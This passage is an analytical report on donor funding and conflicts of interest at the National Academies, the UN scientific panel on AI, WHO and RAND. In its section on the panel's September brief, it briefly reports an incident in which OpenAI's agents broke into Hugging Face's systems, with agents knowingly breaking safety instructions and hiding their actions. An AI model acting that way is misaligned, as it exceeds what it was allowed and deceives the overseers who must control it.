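The Air Force study, which the machine learning committee cited, covered a related subject. The Academies would therefore have done some work on testing AI systems without Open Philanthropy's money, though perhaps not on civilian uses such as cars and medical robots.

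### The Sackler donations

The rules for sponsors do not cover a donor who gives to the institution without paying for a study. Between 2000 and 2017 the National Academy of Sciences accepted about $19 million from members of the Sackler family, the owners of Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The Academies were advising the government on opioids during some of those years. The gifts were not secret, but few people knew about them until The New York Times' *Sacklers Gave Millions to Institution That Advises on Opioid Policy* (2023) drew attention to them.

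One of the reports in question, published in 2011, estimated that 100 million Americans had chronic pain, a figure that proved to be highly inflated. According to the NZ Herald, the report gave drug makers a talking point for their sales campaigns and influenced the Food and Drug Administration to approve at least one potent opioid. POGO noted that nine of the panel's 19 members had relevant financial ties or relationships within three years of working on the study.

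The second episode came in 2016, when the FDA asked the Academies to form a committee on opioid policy. The Academies had received $10 million from the Sacklers a few months earlier. According to Steinbrook (2023), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, a senator objected and the Academies removed four people from the panel.

The National Academies replied in its *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) that it had frozen the funds in 2019 and had never used them for an advisory study on opioids. There is no evidence that the Sacklers chose any report's questions, committee members or wording. But the reply does not settle whether officials who hoped for another large gift treated the subject more gently, and the NZ Herald reported that the Academies had not publicly reviewed the matter. The panel members' own ties more likely explain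 the faults of the 2011 report, since the members wrote it.

More than 75 members of the Academies demanded an explanation of the Sackler family's donations, according to Artdaily's *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*. Marcia McNutt, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in a letter that the family was unwilling to take the money back, according to a newspaper column by Falbaum.

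The terms of the gifts also made them hard to repurpose, so in April 2024 the Academy asked a court in Washington for permission to remove the family's name from four funds, combine them and change their purpose, according to the National Academies' *NAS Seeks Court’s Relief to Rename and Repurpose Sackler Funds* (2024). The New York Times' *National Sciences Academy Asks Court to Strip Sackler Name From Endowment* reported that the money had grown to about $30 million by then.

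The Academy thanks its private donors in the National Academy of Sciences' annual *Report of the Treasurer* (2024), but a doctor who reads a report on pain is unlikely to look there. The machine learning report disclosed its funding more visibly, naming Open Philanthropy on its copyright page and in its preface. Its front matter did not mention that Open Philanthropy's main donor had been an early investor in Anthropic. That omission probably mattered little in a study of cars and power grids, but it would matter a great deal in a study of how to test Claude.

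### Undisclosed ties on the crops committee

In 2016 the Academies published a report on genetically engineered crops. In a 2017 paper in PLoS ONE, Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab checked whether the committee's members had financial ties to industry, such as patents or research funding from companies, and compared their findings with the report's disclosures. According to BioEdge, six of the 20 members had at least one reportable financial conflict, and the report disclosed none of these conflicts.

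This kind of study can show that a tie existed but not that it changed a conclusion. A plant scientist may hold a patent because she is a leading expert, and a committee without anyone like her might know less about crops. Readers could not weigh these possibilities because the Academies had not disclosed the ties.

The Academies had last updated their conflict policy in 2003. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that they had agreed to review it and to start noting members' potential conflicts in published reports. Taylor wrote in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that McNutt announced the revision on 1 May 2017. Journalists had analysed in 2014 the industry ties behind the 2011 pain report, so the Academies had known about the problem for about three years.

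Disclosure was still incomplete. POGO examined a later 14-person committee that studied alleged overcharging by drug makers. The Academies had disclosed conflicts for two members but had not disclosed the ties of seven others, so most members had ties. The Academies themselves had received millions of dollars from drug companies, and POGO complained that the committee's report did not give the full picture.

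Today's stricter policy treats patents as financial interests and counts research funding from an affected company as a conflict unless the company awarded the money on merit and placed no restrictions on the work or its publication. Some members of the crops committee might not qualify under it. But the Academies still rely heavily on members to report their own ties, and outsiders had to expose the gaps on the pain, crops and drug pricing committees. The policy covers committee members and study sponsors but not gifts to the institution, so it would not have prevented the Sackler problem.

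### Fewer federal contracts

The Academies have lost federal contracts since 2025. Government had been their main source of money, so they now have a stronger reason to seek foundations and companies as sponsors. In their statement of principles, they acknowledge an "evolving sponsor landscape" and commit to advising the private sector as well as the government. It is not clear how much of the lost income private sponsors have replaced.

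The loss could make the Academies less willing to refuse a badly framed question, and that willingness is their main protection against one. A governing board trying to avoid layoffs may be more likely to accept a foundation's proposal that assumes its own answer than a board with plenty of federal work. But dependence on Washington also had a drawback, because the Academies' federal work has always changed with each administration's priorities. Private sponsors could pay for studies that the current administration doesn't want.

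The Academies' principles limit how far private sponsors can fill the gap. The Academies promise to assess each sponsor's suitability and to avoid sponsors that people may see as advocates for specific policy or social outcomes. This rule wouldn't protect them much if they applied it loosely, but a strict reading would exclude many philanthropies and any AI company that lobbies, leaving few private sponsors for studies of AI. Coefficient Giving would be a borderline case, since it funds technical research but also has well-known views about the dangers of AI.

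Private sponsors might also shift their money to activities with different rules. Besides full studies, the National Academies offer sponsors workshops, roundtables, short issue papers and rapid consultations with experts. The 2025 conflict policy does not apply to roundtables or to committees that plan workshops, which come under other policies. A company that could not put an employee on a committee studying its product might still pay for a roundtable on the subject, where its executives could meet the officials who regulate it.

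For full studies, the Academies could recruit several sponsors with different interests. A foundation worried about advanced AI, a carmaker and a consumer group would probably not agree on a question that favoured only one of them. But each would also have to agree to any substantive change of scope, so a committee that wanted to follow new evidence might have to persuade three sponsors instead of one.

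## The UN scientific panel on AI and the World Health Organization's experience with gifts

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI picks its own topics, whereas a sponsor at the National Academies pays for a single study and negotiates its question. Governments created the UN panel without giving it new money, so it depends on gifts. When the panel published its first report in July 2026, it thanked four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the eBay founder's philanthropy. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has relied on donors for much longer, and researchers have compared its spending with the world's health needs.

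### A mandate without a budget

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter briefs on topics they choose. Military AI is outside their remit.

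The panel summarises existing research and doesn't test models or run experiments. Its work will therefore reflect any skew in the research that companies and philanthropies have paid for, even if none of them funds the panel. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that industry funds much AI research and that this favours commercial applications over work on how AI affects society. He negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The panel can identify missing research, and its first report has a section on such gaps, but it can't do that research itself.

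The Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", which meant no new budget. It also encouraged states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute, provided the contributions were made public. It did not cap the size of a gift, forbid earmarks or bar AI developers such as OpenAI from giving, though none of the four donors so far is an AI developer.

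The Assembly also did not write rules of procedure for the AI panel. At the UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), member governments set the rules for handling conflicts of interest, drafting reports and settling disagreements. They also approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted some link of this kind between governments and the AI panel, and that richer countries strongly opposed it. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. This left the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to work out the rules while also producing a report.

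Governments can close the panel, although they can't edit its reports. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in its 2027–28 session, so the members have reason to show governments that their work is useful.

### Choosing the members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for panel members in the autumn of 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. At their first meeting, in March, they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also advises Britain's Alignment Project, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

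The Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General made his list: the International Telecommunication Union, the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). ODET now coordinates the panel's secretariat. The US representative complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly still appointed the nominee, who is a managing director at Sberbank.

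The UN's *Panel Members* lists four people whose main jobs are at large American technology companies: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Their presence made Oweke doubt whether the panel could keep its distance from the industry. At least five other members run or helped to found smaller companies, including Multiverse Computing in Spain and Lelapa AI in South Africa. Excluding everyone with a commercial tie would remove people who know how companies build AI systems, and probably some of the panel's few experts from Africa.

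Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. Negotiators strengthened this rule during 2025. An early draft (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The next draft (UN, 2025) required disclosure but dropped those three adjectives, which may have left candidates more room to decide what counted as a conflict.

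The resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. The public is entitled to know who gives money to the panel, but not what its members own, who else pays them or who funds their research. The resolution also does not say who should review a disclosure or when a member should stay out of a discussion. As UN experts on mission, members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise bars them from letting an employer tell them what to write, but it does not address a member who sincerely shares the employer's view.

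The panel's first report illustrates where a recusal rule would help. Its executive summary praises AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of what AI can do for science. Almost any scientist would have chosen the same example, but a DeepMind research leader is on the panel. A short note on who drafted the passage would have settled whether that member helped write it.

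### The donors and the secretariat

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed its four donors on the last page of the July report. The secretariat wrote that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without their financial and in-kind contributions. It did not give amounts, separate cash from in-kind contributions or describe any conditions. The Assembly wanted contributions made public "in the interest of full transparency", and naming donors without giving amounts is a weak way to meet that aim.

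One known cost is travel. The members did most of their work in more than 60 online meetings, but met for three days in April 2026 in the lower house of Spain's parliament in Madrid. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez opened the meeting by calling for AI "governed by common rules for all", according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). When the Spanish Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) welcomed the appointment of a Spanish member, it noted that Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the resolution that created the panel. The Spanish government is also paying for a UN centre on AI governance in Valencia.

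Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the panel's members had held crucial discussions at the Madrid meeting about the report's structure and scope, and had set up a small editorial group to make urgent decisions. He said more such meetings would be vital and asked governments to keep paying for them, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). A donor could affect the panel's work by paying for some meetings and not others, even without asking for changes to the text. There is no sign that Spanish officials took part in the discussions of scope, and all 40 members could attend the editorial group's later meetings.

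The secretariat is a more permanent channel for donor influence. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, coordinates it through ODET, which has its own policy mandate and also raises money for the panel. Oweke says governments did not want to give ODET this role and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. He adds that UN bodies compete for shrinking donations and sometimes lobby governments to expand their mandates. Staff in such an office might favour topics that appeal to donors, even if no donor asks them to.

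ODET takes foundation money for other AI work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* lists a $1 million grant to the office in 2025 to design national or regional "AI centres". The panel did not have to list the grant because it was not for the panel, but ODET coordinates the secretariat.

The UN has partly separated the secretariat from the scientific work. Three editors from the United Nations University helped draft the report and answered to the panel, not to ODET, on its substance. The UN says that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. A donor who wanted a sentence removed would therefore have to persuade the experts, but could more easily affect how many meetings, editors and briefs the panel gets.

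### The July critique

A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complained that the panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions and had not published its members' interests. They wrote that "this is not evidence of capture", but they wanted the information because nobody could rule capture in or out without it.

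They also criticised the report's priorities. In their view, it focused most on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covered the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. They wrote that this emphasis resembled the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen and ranked its topics.

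The report's structure only partly supports them. Three of the eight headings in its chapter on the evidence concern the speed of AI progress, the few companies that build frontier models, and AI agents, which act with little supervision. The other five cover unequal inputs and outcomes, countries' unequal capacity to influence AI, the conditions that make AI useful, damage to a shared sense of reality, and human rights. Headings are a crude measure, since a short passage on losing control of AI may worry readers more than several pages on languages. But the range of headings suggests that the panel was not interested only in catastrophe.

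Three weeks before the critique appeared, Bengio had told the General Assembly how the panel chose its topics. The panel as a whole picked the seven themes it thought most relevant to policy, and members ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Volunteers ran the groups and staffed the editorial group. This suggests that the members set the agenda, not the donors or the secretariat, but it does not explain why they preferred these themes. Relying on volunteers also gives more say to members with time to spare, who may be the ones with large staffs or sympathetic employers.

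The topic of the panel's first brief, its next choice, fits the critique better. The brief, published in September, covers the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) described a real system that had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio has worked on loss of control for years, and his nonprofit LawZero is trying to build AI that avoids it. But the break-in was among the year's most important AI incidents, and a scientific panel that ignored it would have looked odd.

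Neither the report nor the brief obviously follows the donors' interests. Germany, Japan and Spain are not known for a special concern about losing control of AI, while several panel members have written about it. If anyone steered the panel towards catastrophic risk, it was much more likely to be its members than its funders. A rule on gifts would not address the members' influence, which depends on whom the UN appoints.

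Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that this emphasis helps the industry whoever chose it, because warnings about AI's terrifying power work as free advertising for the companies and draw attention away from the people who build the systems. The September brief is hard to read as an advertisement, because it reached two conclusions that could each lose a company customers. It concluded that OpenAI's case showed neglect of basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

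Tucker and colleagues' stronger point was that the panel relied heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them, even though it had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. To correct for that, the panel would have to say where each important number came from and how much weight it deserved.

The critics disclosed ties of their own. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors, has also given grants to Tech Policy Press, which published both critiques.

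### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September, four days after the panel announced its brief, the British news site Byline Times published an investigation of the panel. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation.

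One can acknowledge a conflict of interest without conceding that a donor changed a finding. Several of the panel's ties appear in public documents, and for each it is possible to say what further evidence would show influence.

| Who | What public documents show | What would show influence |
|---|---|---|
| Omidyar Network | Its fund supported the panel; Omidyar Network bought Anthropic shares in 2024 | Conditions on the gift, or a text that changed after the donor saw it |
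| Yoshua Bengio | He is co-president of LawZero, which won a grant from Britain's Alignment Project; OpenAI and Anthropic are among that project's backers | Criticism of either company that he softened or removed |
| Four members at American technology companies | Their employers are Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce | Changes they made to passages about their employers |
| Spain | It co-led the negotiations, supported the panel and hosted its April meeting | A request from officials to change the report's scope |

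Omidyar Network's purchase of Anthropic shares gave it an interest in the company's value, although the money went to the bankrupt exchange FTX, not to Anthropic. The harsh brief about OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, therefore doesn't prove that the panel was free of this donor's influence. But the brief also criticised training methods that the whole industry uses, which would be an unlikely way to help an Anthropic shareholder.

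LawZero, which Bengio leads, benefits from the Alignment Project, a fund to which OpenAI contributed. Bengio then co-chaired a panel that judged OpenAI's conduct severely. If the grant gave him a motive for leniency, it had no visible effect. LawZero might also gain if governments came to believe that today's agents are unsafe, since it is developing an alternative. Bengio would have that interest even if OpenAI had given the Alignment Project nothing.

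The panel does not appear to have published conflict rules or members' declarations in response to the July critique. In late September the UN's list of members still gave only short biographies, which named employers but not investments, consulting fees or research grants. When the panel announced its brief, it repeated that the secretariat does not direct the panel's work and did not mention recusals.

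The panel could draw on how other bodies handle experts' conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, lets the public search its experts' declarations of interests. WHO discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing each member's declaration and adding a committee with rules on recusal. They leave both steps to the member states, which set up the panel, and the UN Secretariat, which supports it.

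### What earmarked money did to WHO

WHO also publishes declared interests, but most of its trouble with donors has come from its budget. Member states pay compulsory dues, called assessed contributions, based mainly on the size of their economies. WHO can spend this money on any part of the programme its members have approved. Governments, foundations and other donors add voluntary contributions. In recent years dues have covered less than a fifth of WHO's spending. Fully flexible gifts have covered only a few percent more, and donors have earmarked most of the rest for particular diseases, countries or projects.

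The Gates Foundation has been one of WHO's largest contributors, supplying roughly a tenth of its income. Much of that money has gone towards eradicating polio, which WHO's members resolved to do in 1988, more than a decade before the foundation existed in its present form. The foundation therefore backed a goal that governments had already set, although critics often cite its polio funding as proof that a private donor sets WHO's priorities. If the foundation steered WHO, it did so by affecting how much WHO did about polio compared with other goals that its members had approved but donors were not eager to fund.

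In a 2008 paper in The Lancet, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and colleagues compared WHO's budgets with estimates of the death and illness caused by different groups of diseases. In 2006–07, WHO assigned 87 percent of the money they examined to infectious diseases, 12 percent to noncommunicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, and less than 1 percent to injuries and violence. Noncommunicable diseases caused about six in ten deaths worldwide at the time. A larger share of voluntary money than of dues went to infectious diseases.

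That last comparison is the most useful for judging the donors' effect, because the same agency was spending both kinds of money in the same years. If WHO's staff preferred infectious diseases, they would probably have favoured them about equally with dues and with gifts. But the comparison does not isolate the donors' effect, because WHO may have spent its dues on neglected subjects when it expected gifts to cover infectious diseases. Its spending from dues would then look more balanced than it would have been without donors.

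The burden of disease is also a poor guide to how an agency should spend its next dollar. A vaccine campaign costs far more to run than advice on taxing tobacco, though the advice may save as many lives. Some common diseases have no cheap treatment, and other agencies may already be paying to treat those that do. A fairer test would compare each programme's income with the budget that member states approved for it. WHO calls the programmes whose income falls short "pockets of poverty". They persist because WHO can't move earmarked money from a programme with plenty of donors to one with few.

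The members approve a budget, and donors pay for the parts they like. By the end of two years, the agency has done more of some things and less of others than the members voted for, even though every gift may have matched an approved goal.

### Raising the dues

WHO's members agreed in 2022 to change this. By then one critic had called the funding model "fundamentally rotten" (quoted in The Manila Times, 2024). The members aimed to raise dues to half of WHO's core budget by 2030–31, measured against the 2022–23 budget, of which dues then covered about a fifth. Each rise needs a separate vote. The members approved a 20 percent increase for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27, which together would bring dues to just under a third of the 2022–23 core budget if every country paid.

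WHO also began asking donors for more flexible and predictable money. In October 2024 it held an event in Berlin to widen its group of donors, and gathered pledges worth $700 million towards its 2025–2028 budget, on top of $300 million already promised by the European and African Unions. Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said that a handful of countries had been carrying too much of the cost and that it should rest on "many more shoulders". Germany promised at least €360 million, or about $392 million. If the $700 million included that pledge, Germany accounted for more than half of it.

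Then, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The US had owed the largest share of dues, 22 percent, and had also been among the biggest voluntary donors. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The other members still approved the second rise in dues, of 20 percent, in May 2025, so the reform continued. But if nobody makes up the American share, WHO will have about 6 percent less in dues than it had before the rise. The next rise would come with the budget for 2028–29, which the members are due to consider in 2027.

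The withdrawal showed that dues, which protect an agency from donors who want to choose its projects, don't protect it from a government that decides to leave. WHO's dependence on a few rich states put both its dues and its gifts at risk. Dues can also become a larger share of the budget because the total has shrunk, so the percentage can improve while the agency does less.

### What a panel of 40 can learn from WHO

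The AI panel needs far less money than WHO. WHO needs billions of dollars to run vaccination campaigns and send teams to epidemics, while the panel needs meetings, editors and perhaps pay for members who can't afford to volunteer. Raising WHO's dues has taken years of negotiation, but the General Assembly could cover the panel's basic costs from the UN's regular budget without much affecting any country's contribution. Its reluctance to do so is a political choice, and it made the panel dependent on donors for an amount that would be tiny in WHO's budget.

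A small budget also makes each gift more important. If a donor to WHO withdraws from one disease programme, the rest of the agency goes on working, but if one of the panel's four donors pays for its only in-person meeting and then loses interest, the panel may not meet in person the following year. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that no single government's money pays for a particular output. That would help if enough donors joined the pool.

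The panel faces a milder form of the problem WHO has had with earmarks. A donor that wanted a brief on AI and jobs could offer to pay for extra researchers to help write it, and the panel might produce that brief before one it considered more urgent. The resolution would allow such an offer as long as the gift was publicly disclosed. The panel could reduce the risk by choosing its topics before discussing money with anyone and by asking ODET's fundraisers to seek support only for the whole programme of work.

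The Lancet study's method can't be applied to the UN panel. Health researchers broadly agree on how to count deaths and years of illness, so they can compare WHO's spending with a common, if imperfect, measure. AI researchers have no common unit for the harm from biased hiring software, fraud and a possible loss of control over future systems, and they disagree about whether loss of control is likely at all. As a result, nobody can calculate what share of the panel's pages should go to catastrophic risk.

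WHO's members approve a budget before donors choose what to fund, so anyone can compare the plan with what the money eventually paid for. The AI panel could allow a similar comparison by publishing its ranked list of candidate topics, with reasons for the ranking, before each year's fundraising begins. Outsiders could then see if topics near the top were not written about while a topic favoured by a donor moved up from tenth place.

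## RAND, policy fellows and donors' money in think tanks

The UN panel has four donors and writes one main report a year. RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, according to its *How We're Funded*. RAND's researchers advise the Pentagon, testify to Congress and sometimes help officials draft policy. A donor to RAND therefore supports people who work much closer to government decisions than the panel's members do.

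RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It now runs four federally funded research and development centres, which study national and homeland security. Its other divisions work on health, education and the economy. RAND also accepts gifts.

RAND says its research subjects are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", and that philanthropy and a modest endowment pay for work that is "too new or too urgent" for ordinary clients. By that account, gifts mildly steer RAND's research by funding work it might not otherwise do.

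### Eight gifts from one funder

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made at least eight gifts to RAND between April 2023 and September 2025, worth $58.5 million in total. It left the first seven to the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny.

| Date | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| May 2023 | $16.5 million | Biosecurity research and training |
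| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
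| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI models |

Open Philanthropy seems to have increased the biosecurity gift after making it. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) put it at $10 million, Open Philanthropy later listed it at $14 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* lists it at $16.5 million.

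The gifts are small compared with RAND's total income. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show revenue of $510.7 million in the year to September 2024 and $555.7 million in the year after. Federal agencies supplied about nine tenths of what RAND earned from American contracts and grants. Open Philanthropy's four gifts in the first of those years totaled $24 million, less than 5 percent of revenue.

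Open Philanthropy's four gifts were a much larger part of RAND's donations. RAND recorded $32.7 million in contributions that year. If it booked all four gifts as contributions at the time, Open Philanthropy may have supplied nearly three quarters of the total. Contributions then tripled to $96.7 million, while Open Philanthropy's new gifts fell to $12.5 million. Around 2020, RAND had received only $9.9 million from donors, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners*. Open Philanthropy's share of RAND's spending on AI would be the most useful figure, but the accounts don't list that spending separately.

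### What a discretionary gift buys

A client who commissions a RAND study signs a contract setting out the work, the timetable and the date of the final report. RAND earns the money as it does the work. The client therefore has a large say in the research question, much like a sponsor at the National Academies.

Open Philanthropy did not commission particular studies with its discretionary gifts to RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes how Matheny used the first gift to launch two initiatives, the training programme and the research fund, though he could have spent it on something else. This discretion gave the funder less control over each research question than a federal client has. It also meant that nobody outside RAND had to approve the questions, whereas a federal agency must at least justify its research budget to Congress.

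Open Philanthropy still chose whom to trust with the money. It said it had been "impressed with Matheny’s past work on technology and security", which it knew well because it had funded much of it. Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding, with $97 million between 2019 and 2021. A donor that finds a president who shares its priorities has little need to write them into a grant agreement, and choosing that person can affect an agenda as much as an earmark would.

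Repeated gifts also give a think tank's president a reason to keep the donor happy. Good Ventures' records of *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* show new money going to programmes that earlier gifts had supported. If Matheny had spent the first gift on, say, bias in hiring software, Open Philanthropy could have declined to make a second, though there is no sign that it ever threatened to do so.

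Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official who also briefed the National Academies' machine learning committee, recommended the October 2023 gift recorded in the funder's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. That month Politico reported that he was one of Anthropic's four board members. Open Philanthropy said he held no financial interest in the company. Directors normally owe a duty to their company even if they own no shares, so it would have been better for someone else to recommend gifts for research on AI policy.

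The Canary gift is a more ordinary earmark. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which copies the funder's records, describes it as support for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities and sharing the findings to inform policy. RAND runs Canary with the independent testing organisation METR. Most of the project's money came through the Audacious Project, through which several donors jointly fund large proposals. It raised about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Open Philanthropy's $10 million may be part of that total or separate from it.

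RAND's *Canary* credits the Audacious Project and adds that RAND's "discretionary research funds" support related work. If those funds include Open Philanthropy's earlier gifts, a reader of that page would not learn where the money came from, even if nobody meant to hide the donor's name.

### The dispute over Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its first principle was that AI "must be safe and secure", which would require standardised evaluations (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4 required NIST to develop standards for safe AI, and companies to report to the government on how they trained and tested "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could pose serious security risks.

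That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped write the order. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas summarised the article in a hostile letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. According to Cruz, Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND assisted the White House. A spokesperson later said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported a larger role, saying that a senior RAND information scientist and colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

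Parts of the letter from Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee, are unreliable. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it is not. He also wrote that the order let officials monitor any company "even considering developing" an AI model. The reporting rule initially applied only to models trained with more computing power than any existing model was thought to have used, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

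A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That does not rule out a role for his staff, and RAND did not deny helping. RAND and its funder had already answered the broader charge in October, when Politico examined their work on AI. RAND's Jeffrey Hiday said that "strict guidelines" kept funders from influencing its analysis, and that the year's gifts had no bearing on its recommendations about long-term AI dangers. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy denied that the organisation, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests".

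RAND's *Research Integrity* lists safeguards for its published work: quality reviews, screening of projects for conflicts of interest, and disclosure of who paid for each published study. But a draft passage for the White House is not a published study, and readers of the executive order had no funding statement.

In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report", that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. Hiday explained that the plan was not yet final.

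There is fairly good evidence that RAND affected the order, but much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy's money caused it to do so. Matheny had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House until June 2022, and Alstott had worked there alongside him. They had the contacts and the interest before the first of these gifts arrived in April 2023, and White House officials might well have called them even without the money.

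As further evidence, Cruz said that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. But much of the order had probably been written by then, since Biden signed it only six weeks later. Alstott may have influenced the draft, or he may have recommended to Congress what he already knew the White House favoured.

The gifts could still have influenced the order by paying for people's time. If a researcher paid from the new fund wrote part of section 4, Open Philanthropy contributed to the text without requesting any of it. RAND's time records would show whether this happened. Cruz asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order, and of anyone there who had been paid by another organisation. The White House's drafts would show how much of RAND's wording survived, but the public can't request Biden's presidential records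 until January 2030. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it now matters less in practice.

Critics also disagreed about who would profit from the policies that RAND's staff favoured. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because few companies could afford to comply. Levine replied that rules aimed only at the most advanced models would burden those two companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. Raji's argument is stronger for a licence that every new entrant must obtain, while Levine's is stronger for a reporting duty that applies only to the largest models. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

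Anthropic's co-founder Clark publicly opposed the kind of licensing plan Alstott was promoting, which is evidence against the idea that RAND was working for Anthropic. Shortly before Biden signed the order, Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. RAND reviewed the position for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". He left the trust that December. It would have been better to avoid this tie, but Alstott was promoting a licensing plan months before Matheny joined the trust.

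### Fellows on outside salaries

Donors also pay for people to work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Horizon's founders ran the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had their own legal entity. By September 2024 Matheny was on Horizon's board, according to Cruz's letter.

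In October 2023 Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded through Horizon. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

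Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not send fellows to particular congressional offices, and Levine said Open Philanthropy had no active role in screening, training or placing them. The offices presumably chose from the fellows Horizon had accepted. This prevents a donor from imposing a candidate on a senator, but Horizon still decides which fellows are available.

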